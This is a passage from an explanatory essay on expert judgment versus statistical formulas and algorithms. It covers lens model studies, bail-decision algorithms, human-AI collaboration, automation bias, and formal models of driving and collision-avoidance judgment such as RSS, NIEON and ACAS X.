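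Suppose that a doctor works in a fairly predictable setting (Re = 0.8), weights the cues almost ideally (G = 0.95), is somewhat inconsistent (Rs = 0.7), and picks up nothing that the sums miss (C = 0). The doctor's accuracy is

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.53

while the model's is

0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

The doctor could make up the difference by noticing things outside the formula. The two square roots are 0.6 and 0.714, and their product is 0.428. To beat the formula, the doctor needs 0.532 + 0.428·C to be greater than 0.76, so C has to exceed about 0.53. That takes more than a modest amount of extra insight, because what the doctor sees beyond the formula would have to track what the formula gets wrong about as closely as the doctor's predictions as a whole track the outcomes.

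Real values of C are much lower. In Goldberg's data the averages were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08, and the typical psychologist would have needed a C of about 0.13 to outperform the model. The psychologists outperformed it in one of the seven groups of patients, by 0.20 to 0.13. In that group their weights matched the real ones poorly (G = 0.24), so a model that copied those weights was poor too, and C was 0.19.

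Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered these numbers from 78 papers covering 259 settings and almost 320,000 judgments. The average judge scored 0.55 and the average model of a judge 0.64. At the average values of the other terms (G = 0.81, Re = 0.79, Rs = 0.80), a judge would need a C of roughly 0.35 to beat the model. Novices averaged a C of 0.03 and experts 0.17. Experts therefore seem to notice things that a weighted sum leaves out, but usually not enough to make up for their inconsistency. Experts were more consistent than novices once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks, but no better at weighting the cues.

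Models have only a slight advantage over experts. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback, because people seldom get it in real life. Models beat judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts. On medical tasks the average gain was zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a smaller set of tasks for measurement error, the medical gain rose to 0.35, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method.

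Averaging several people's judgments also reduces inconsistency, without a formula. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, which cancels much of the random error. The average scored 0.35, better than the typical model and slightly better than a model of the average itself, at 0.33. Few hospitals could assign 29 doctors to one case, but those with enough doctors could get the same benefit from second opinions.

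### What people add

Goldberg's result could mean that experts have good policies but follow them badly. If so, a model built from an expert should beat a model with arbitrary weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this, as Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). For each task, they made 10,000 formulas that gave every cue a weight of random size but the right sign, so that better test scores, for example, counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

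| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
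| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat both every time. The experts' particular weights therefore added little accuracy. Almost any weights will work if the cues are relevant and each counts in the right direction. This holds even when the true value is not a simple sum. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value with a formula that multiplied its features together, and adding the features still predicted the values almost perfectly.

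Somebody still has to pick the cues, and Dawes thought people excelled at this. He and Corrigan had concluded that a good forecaster needs only to choose the right variables and add them up. Their best medical example was a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. Expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded a number of features, and rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

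Dawes also described a dispute over ammunition in Denver. In 1974 the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an armed person, but opponents said the bullets caused far worse injuries. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, got the policymakers to name three goals: stopping someone from shooting back, avoiding serious injury, and not harming bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these goals. Since nobody could agree on how much each goal should count, the psychologists weighted them equally and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them. The city council accepted it.

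Dawes admitted in a footnote that the weights had hardly mattered, because all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both stopping power and harm. Any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight. People's judgment about what to measure settled the dispute.

Critics told Dawes that better judges would do better, and he replied that the critics had had 25 years to find such judges. In one apparent exception, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled the financial figures, which were very unevenly spread, and found that most of the models did better than the officers. Predictions based only on each firm's ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

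### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for sometimes ignoring a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. It uses facts such as his age and subject, and it has a good record. Then his doctor mentions that he broke his leg this morning. Anyone sensible would rightly ignore the formula, even though nobody has collected statistics on professors with broken legs.

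The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data used to build it. Adding a term for them would help with this case but not with other unforeseen events, such as a power cut at the cinema. The injured cyclist hidden behind the stopped lorry is a broken-leg case for a driverless car that follows a fixed rule about lorries.

Such cases barely affect averages like those in the lens model studies. If a doctor spots one fatal drug allergy in 1,000 patients and a formula misses it, the doctor's and the formula's predictions will still correlate with the outcomes almost equally well. This matters little in most of Dawes's examples, since wrongly rejecting one brilliant student does a university little harm, but in safety-critical work that one case may be the reason for having a person there.

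Meehl's professor is an easy case because the leg is certainly broken and its effect on the evening's plans is obvious. People who can override a formula tend to do so for much weaker reasons. In a study by Melton that Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Counsellors who already knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, so their adjustments generally made it less accurate. Seeing the prediction did help the weaker counsellors, who then did as well as the good ones.

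Overriding the yes-or-no predictions of a formula that is usually right reduces mistakes only if the person can pick out cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time. Suppose that a formula makes 1,000 predictions and gets 800 right, and a person overrides 100 of them. If the person chooses those cases no better than at random, the formula was right in about 80 of them, so the overrides correct about 20 mistakes and create about 80, and the total number of mistakes rises from 200 to about 260. If the formula was wrong in 60 of the chosen cases, the overrides correct 60 mistakes and create 40, and the total falls to 180.

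That calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in safety-critical work. A remote operator who stops a car because of something odd behind a lorry will usually delay the passengers for nothing. But if ignoring such hunches would occasionally mean running over a cyclist, stopping may be right even when the hunch is wrong 99 times in 100. This is a reason to make it easier to override a machine when the change is towards caution than when it is away from it. It applies only where one option really is safer, and stopping isn't always safer, as the Cruise robotaxi that braked in the middle of a junction shows.

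### When experts can trust their intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions were often excellent. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They argued that whether an intuition deserves trust depends on how predictable the setting is and whether the person has had enough opportunity to learn its regularities.

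Fire commanders and nurses in neonatal wards can meet both conditions. Burning buildings and sick babies give off reliable signs, and the results come soon enough for people to connect them with what they saw. People who pick shares or forecast politics decades ahead fail the first condition, and experience can't make up for that. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is skilled, because people can feel equally sure about unskilled ones. A professional may be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another, without noticing where the skill ends.

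Meeting both conditions may not be enough. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, there was no sign that telling people the outcome after each judgment improved their performance, but explaining how the cues were related to the outcome did improve it. Most of those people had practised for only about a hundred trials, far less practice than a nurse gets in years on a ward, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that experience alone improves judgment.

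The conditions also give reason to doubt that human intuition will catch a machine's rare failures. People learn to recognise a situation by meeting it repeatedly, and rare failures give them few chances to do so. A pilot may have an excellent feel for ordinary turbulence but almost none for a kind of sensor fault that occurs once in a career. Simulators help, but only with faults that somebody has thought to simulate.

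### Bail judges

American judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In many places the law requires them to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court or commit another crime. This makes bail decisions unusually good for comparing judges with algorithms, because both are supposed to predict the same thing.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of cases from New York City. They had to deal with the fact that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Their solution used differences between judges, who receive roughly similar cases but vary a lot in strictness. It worked like this:

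1. Take the defendants whom the lenient judges released. Their behaviour is on record.
2. Let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them, one after another, until it has jailed as large a share of all defendants as a strict judge does.
3. Compare the crimes of those who are still free with the crimes of the people whom the strict judge released.

In a simulation of the whole city, using the algorithm instead of the judges' decisions could have cut crime by people awaiting trial by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 40% without increasing crime. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, wrote in a later paper that the judges released many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

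Judges see things that the algorithm cannot, such as how a defendant behaves in court. This information could have given them good reason to depart from the algorithm's predictions, but on average it did not. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were useful information. Goldberg had reached the same finding more than forty years earlier.

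New York's judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so the study could not show how they would have used them. In their 2023 paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Some overrides reflect only a preference for releasing more or fewer people, which is a matter of values rather than a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

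About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than picking cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts it lacked and to react less to a recent dramatic case.

Some people can tell an unusual fact that justifies overriding a formula from a mere hunch, but they are a minority, so a rule that gives everyone the same power to override will mostly give it to people who can't. A court could in principle record each judge's overrides and give more discretion to those who use it well, but it would need hundreds of overrides per judge. An operator who takes over from a machine twice a year would not produce that much evidence in a whole career.

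### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. On average, the combination beat the person alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That loss was 0.23 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

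The results depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Those people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. In another experiment, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at noticing when the machine is wrong.

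Most of these experiments used systems older than today's chatbots, but the pattern still has implications for newer ones. As machines improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel-review task rather than the bird task.

In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in late 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In their second trial, published in February 2025, 92 doctors described how they would manage patients, which involves weighing risks as well as naming a disease. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

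How doctors and a machine work together makes some difference. In a 2025 trial, Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a system that made its own diagnosis and then set out where it and the clinician agreed and differed. Clinicians who used ordinary reference sources scored 75%. Those who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%. The AI alone scored about 90%, so clinicians who worked with it closed much of the gap but, on average, did not improve on its score.

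All three trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record. Two larger studies took place in real clinics. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, reported on nearly 40,000 visits in Nairobi. An AI system ran in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible mistake. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the system made about 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report getting better.

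The other was MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, whose final results appeared in January 2026. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening. It produced no more false alarms and required a little over half as much reading work.

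The Nairobi system checked clinicians' work, and the Swedish system decided which scans most needed attention. Neither required a person to approve or reject a machine's verdict on every case. The studies show that these arrangements beat doctors working without AI. Neither study had a group in which AI worked alone, so they don't show whether the arrangements also beat AI alone. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the trials that used it are now better evidence about how doctors treat advice than about how good the advice can be.

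### Automation bias

People can ignore a machine's good advice, for instance because they have seen it make a mistake and stopped trusting it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. People can also accept bad advice because they rely on the machine too much, which is called automation bias. They may do something wrong because the machine recommended it, or miss something because the machine raised no alarm.

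In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simplified flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and the instructors told them that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event that was plain on the gauges, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, most students followed the aid.

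Expertise gives some protection against a machine's mistakes, but not enough. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced classified about 80% of the scans correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced fell to about 20% and the most experienced to about 46%. In a 2025 trial from Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues planted mistakes in some of the chatbot answers given to doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who saw the mistakes scored about 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for those who saw none.

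Automation bias is partly a reasonable habit. Someone who works beside a system that is right 99 times in 100 would waste much effort by checking it fully every time. But the person is there to catch the one error, and after 99 correct answers they have learned not to look. The EU's AI Act requires human overseers to "stay aware" of this tendency, but the doctors in Pakistan showed it even after training.

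### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, writing about machines that ran chemical plants and flew airliners. Designers often automate because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are likely to be the hardest.

An operator's skill at controlling a process fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again on the day it fails. The operator also lacks the feel for the plant's current state that comes from having controlled it for the past hour, and in an emergency there may be no time to develop it. Monitoring is also difficult because even a motivated person cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a screen where almost nothing happens.

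Bainbridge pointed out that the first generation of operators at an automated plant is misleadingly good, because they learned their skills by running it by hand, which their successors will not have had the chance to do. She also thought the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

A 2025 Polish study suggests that doctors can lose skill within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% before AI was introduced to 22% in the months after. The study was not randomised, and something else, such as a heavier workload, may have caused part of the fall. If the effect is real, people who use AI all day become less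 able to act as a backup for it.

Bainbridge's argument is a serious problem for one version of the human-decider claim. If a rule keeps a person in charge of every decision while a machine does all the work that would keep the person skilled, the person ends up with authority but little judgment. Remedies include making pilots fly by hand regularly and having radiologists read some scans alone. If the machine is better than the person, these remedies reduce performance somewhat on ordinary days, and an operator has to accept that loss to have a competent person available when something goes wrong.

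### Where the experiments stop

Nearly all of these experiments test predictions that can later be checked. Prediction is one of the five things people call judgment, and the experiments test little of the other four. The driver behind the lorry has to predict whether a motorcycle is coming, but also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the rule about the solid line applies. In an experiment with an answer key, the researchers have settled those last two questions before it starts.

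Most of the tasks are also slow. A second's delay doesn't hurt anyone when a psychologist rates a questionnaire or a judge reads a file. The main exception is the flight simulator, and its pilots were students. Results about grades and diagnoses therefore don't show that a formula drives better than a person. Driving also suits people better than many of the tasks in which formulas won, because roads are fairly predictable and drivers find out at once when they have misjudged a bend.

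Critics of the early studies complained that a correlation ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. Dawes answered that most social choices come down to picking the best from a list, which requires only a good ranking. That is true of admitting students, but a self-driving car approaching a junction has to decide whether crossing is safe enough, and ranking that junction against others wouldn't settle the question.

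Dawes's division of labour, in which people decide what to look at and formulas do the adding, is also partly out of date. In his time, a doctor had to turn a biopsy into numbers before a formula could use it. A modern neural network can work directly from the image and learn which cues to use, so it can do part of what he considered the special skill of experts.

People still choose what a machine should predict, and accurate predictions can't show that they chose well. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict each patient's costs as a proxy for illness, and it predicted costs well. But hospitals had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would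 have raised their share of the patients selected for extra care from about 18% to 47%. Comparing the algorithm with a panel of doctors on how well each predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

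## Writing judgment down as rules and equations

When a formula predicts students' grades, somebody else decides what to do with the prediction. Engineers who build driverless cars and aircraft warning systems have to specify the action too. McDowell argued that nobody could write down a good person's whole view of how to live, but his argument doesn't settle how much of a narrower skill people can put into rules and equations.

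### A formula for following distance

Most drivers leave some room in case the car in front brakes, though few could explain how they decide how much. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a formula for that distance. The three researchers, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted a precise version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when they might harm others.

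No car can avoid every crash. A car hemmed in on a motorway, for example, has no escape if a car beside it swerves into it. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model therefore describes a car that never causes a crash and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes. It rests on five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash you can without causing another.

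The formula comes from the first rule. Suppose that the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it speeds up during that moment before it brakes. The smallest safe gap is then

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

and its terms mean the following:

- v and u are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
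- a is the most that the rear car accelerates while it is responding.
- b is the least that the rear car brakes after that.
- B is the most that the front car brakes.

Take two cars that are both travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles an hour. The rear car responds after one second, during which it accelerates at 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². While it is responding, the rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is

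21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops in 40.3 metres and the safe gap falls to 36.3 metres. British learner drivers are taught to leave a two-second gap, which at this speed is 40 metres, between the two calculated gaps.

The formula doesn't determine whether to use 4 or 6. Most cars can brake harder than either on a dry road, so the choice depends on how hard a car should have to brake, given that passengers may be standing in a minibus or a lorry may be close behind. A judgment about what counts as reasonable braking therefore replaces the driver's judgment about how close is too close.

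The front car's braking raises the same question. If it actually brakes at 9 m/s², it stops in 22.2 metres, and in the worst case a gap of 56.5 metres is 2.8 metres too short. A very cautious designer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the gap would then have to be 81.5 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this trade-off and wanted regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates part of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions. It similarly treats the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

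### Why "reasonable" resists definition

Engineers have agreed on a minimum set of assumptions that developers need to make about what other road users might reasonably do, published in 2022 as the standard IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions concern how other people and vehicles move in an initial set of common driving scenarios. A developer who uses RSS must therefore assume some limit on the front car's braking, but the standard doesn't specify the number. Separate guidance from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose such values, update them as a scene changes and check the results. A developer still has to justify choosing 8 m/s² rather than 9, but the assumption is written down where a critic can find it.

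The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason why no standard could settle every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general terms have an "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to some cases and leave others unsettled. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly keeps out cars, but it does not settle whether a child may bring an electric toy car. Hart thought that more careful drafting could not fix this, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided how to balance their aims in cases they have not imagined, such as when peace and quiet in the park conflicts with a child's fun.

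American judges once tried to fix the meaning of reasonable care at railway crossings. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a driver who could not otherwise be sure no train was near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later the Court heard the case of Pokora, a truck driver hit by a train at a crossing where parked boxcars had blocked his view of the track. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out to look might have been useless or even dangerous, since a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to the truck. The Court limited the earlier rule and warned against turning standards of behaviour into rules of law too readily.

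A number such as 6 m/s² has no open texture, since a car either brakes that hard or does not. But a precise rule can be wrong where a vague one would have worked well. For example, no car could brake at 6 m/s² on ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet roads, ice and snow, but a developer must then decide what counts as an icy road, so a smaller problem of open texture remains.

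### Reference drivers

RSS describes how a car should drive, while a reference driver models what a good human would have managed in a particular emergency. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, offers two such models as guidance on what the legal standard's "competent and careful" driver could do. Waymo has built another, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict").

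| | First UN model | Second UN model | Waymo's NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response when a car cuts in | The other car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The two cars' speeds and positions point to a collision | Surprising evidence builds up |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to assess the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s | Depends on the situation |
| Hardest braking | About 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |
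| Can it swerve? | No | No | Yes |

To use a UN model, engineers simulate an emergency with the modelled driver at the wheel. If the driver avoids a crash, the emergency counts as preventable and an automated car must avoid crashing too. If the driver crashes, the emergency counts as unpreventable, though UNECE expects automated cars to avoid some of those crashes as well.

Suppose that an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second, and a car travelling at 15 starts to move across in front of it. The gap between them closes by 10 metres every second. With the first UN model at the wheel:

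1. In the 1.15 seconds before the driver brakes, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres.
2. Over the next 0.6 seconds the braking builds to full strength, and the gap shrinks by about 5.5 metres more.
3. It shrinks by another 3.9 metres before the cars' speeds match.

The modelled driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres at the start. If the other car cuts in 22 metres ahead, the automated car must avoid a crash, but at 20 metres the regulation would not require it to. A driver who reacted half a second faster would need only 16 metres, so the choice of reaction time determines which crashes are acceptable under the regulation.

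Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both UN models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. In each case, they replaced the human driver's recorded braking with a steady speed and used a model to determine when to brake. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

The first model usually braked later than the real driver had, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three cases, all with the other car moving sideways quickly. A person reacts faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift, but this model always waits the same 1.15 seconds. The second model never crashed and typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real driver. It was also oversensitive, and once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

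These drivers had all avoided a crash, which makes them look good, but crashes were so rare among the events Olleja and colleagues started with that this probably made little difference. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues thought the group probably drove no more safely than average. A model of a competent and careful driver should avoid crashes that these drivers avoided, so the first model seems too lenient. The second may be too strict, because it brakes at the first hint of movement and can therefore avoid crashes that no real driver would have seen coming. Regulation No. 157 doesn't include the reasons for these values, though Japan's car manufacturers have published some background to the first model.

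### Waymo's ideal driver

NIEON replaces the fixed delay with a reaction time that depends on the situation. Real emergencies rarely have a clear starting point for timing a reaction. A driver expects the car ahead to keep moving, sees its brake lights, notices it getting bigger, and at some point stops believing that all is well. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes this approach as modelling a response by the gradual build-up of surprising evidence. In NIEON, reaction time increases linearly with the time between the first surprising evidence and the point when the conflict is clear. People mark both moments by hand, following written guidelines, so the model still depends on someone's judgment of when a driver ought to have been surprised.

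Waymo's engineers first ran NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues replaced one of the human drivers in each crash with Waymo's software. Where the software had to brake or swerve hard, they reran the emergency with NIEON in control. They simulated NIEON braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and kept the best result. This gives NIEON an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose one. In 16 emergencies, Waymo's software avoided 12 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. A difference of two means little in so few emergencies, and Waymo developed both the software and NIEON.

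Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark for new software. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that the software must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in each group of similar emergencies. They admit that no human drives like NIEON, since everybody sometimes looks away from the road. Similarly, under Britain's draft safety principles in *Automated vehicles*, comparisons with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

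Engineers can make the test stricter by giving NIEON faster reactions, and Waymo does this for emergencies that involve pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo also counts a simulated collision with a pedestrian as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10% for an adult or 1.5% for a child. These choices seem sensible, partly because the injury estimates do not account for a pedestrian's age. But crash data alone could not have settled how much stricter the test should be for a child.

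### Reacting well and slowing down early

A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows what this kind of test leaves out. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from American accident investigators. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered at most minor injuries. Waymo reported in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

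Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, objected to the comparison. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he thought a careful driver would have adjusted earlier to the school drop-off and avoided a panic stop. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman lists what was in view, including other children and a crossing guard.

Waymo and Koopman could both be right, because they are talking about different moments. NIEON models a driver's response only after an emergency has begun, starting from whatever speed the Waymo was doing. Scanlon and colleagues had stated this limit in their study. The comparison can therefore show that the car reacted better than a person would have, but not that it had been driving at a sensible speed.

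By a rough calculation from approximate speeds, the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached the child if the car had been going 15 miles an hour instead of 17 when the child appeared at the same distance ahead. Over a fixed distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking would stop a car going √253, or about 15.9, miles an hour. This suggests that the decision about how fast to pass the school mattered as much as the speed of the reaction. An engineer could write a rule for that decision too, such as a lower limit near schools at drop-off time, and would then have to decide which other places call for the same caution.

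### A table of advice for pilots

Engineers can specify judgment without writing the rules by hand. Since the 1990s airliners have carried TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its logic as a long set of rules and thresholds, which became hard to change without causing problems elsewhere. For its successor, ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration and its research partners specified what the system should avoid, and a computer worked out the best advice for each situation. Standards bodies approved a version for large aircraft in 2018.

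In its basic form, ACAS X describes an encounter with five facts, which together make up a state:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- how fast one's own aircraft is climbing or descending
- how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending
- the time until they are dangerously close horizontally
- the advice now on display

Designers then assign costs. A near-collision has a very high cost, an alert has a small one, and switching from "climb" to "descend" costs more than leaving the advice alone. The computer also needs probabilities for what happens next, because aircraft change course and pilots take several seconds to respond. It starts with the moment at which the aircraft pass each other, when the outcome is known, and works backwards a second at a time. For every state s it calculates

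J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

where a is a possible piece of advice, including silence, c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. J(s) is the lowest expected cost from that state onwards. The results go into a large table, which the aircraft consults in flight. Since its sensors are imperfect, it averages over the states it might be in.

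The penalties that designers assign to outcomes affect when the system alerts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a near-collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 10. Waiting another second leaves a 0.05% chance of a near-collision, and alerting now leaves a 0.01% chance. Ignoring the penalty for any later alert, the expected penalty is 5 for waiting and 1 + 10 = 11 for alerting, so the system stays silent. A few seconds later, the chances are 0.5% and 0.05%. The expected penalty is now 50 for waiting and 5 + 10 = 15 for alerting, so the system alerts. If the designers had set the penalty for an alert at 100, the system would still be silent.

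By setting that cost at 10, the designers accept up to 1,000 unnecessary alerts to prevent one near-collision. Few experts could say offhand whether 1,000 is the right number. Unnecessary alerts reduce safety because they disrupt traffic and lead crews to distrust the system. An alert is no use if the crew does not follow it, as happened before the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

The developers therefore set the costs by trial and error, without relying on anyone to know the right ones. They tested the table on huge numbers of simulated encounters and on recorded flights, and aviation specialists examined the results. If the system alerted too often when aircraft were passing safely, or changed its advice for little benefit, the developers adjusted the costs and calculated a new table. They repeated this until the specialists accepted the system's behaviour. In simulations, there were fewer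 collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts with the resulting system than with TCAS.

Kant and Aristotle would have recognised the method, because the experts could not have written the table but could see when its advice was wrong in a particular encounter. The final costs are best understood as settings that reproduce what experts found acceptable, not as measurements of what an alert is worth.

### Putting traffic rules in order

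When a machine adds up penalties, many small ones can outweigh a large one. A car that weighs delay against danger might in principle accept a little danger to people if enough passengers were late. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described an alternative that they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook scores how badly an outcome breaks each rule and ranks the rules by priority. Following lower-priority rules more closely can't make up for breaking a higher one.

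The car behind the stopped lorry has three options here, with invented figures:

| Option | Danger to people | Distance over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the lorry to leave | None | 0 m | 20 minutes |
| Pass when the road is clear | None | 30 m | 1 minute |
| Pass now, with a motorcycle coming | High | 30 m | None |

Any sensible rulebook puts danger to people first, which rules out passing in front of the motorcycle. But neither way of ordering the other two rules matches what a good driver does. If the solid line ranks above delay, the car waits for 20 minutes, and would wait all day if it had to, like the CyCab that Morignot and Nashashibi described. If delay ranks above the line, the car crosses whenever the road is clear, even to save two seconds behind a lorry that is about to move off.

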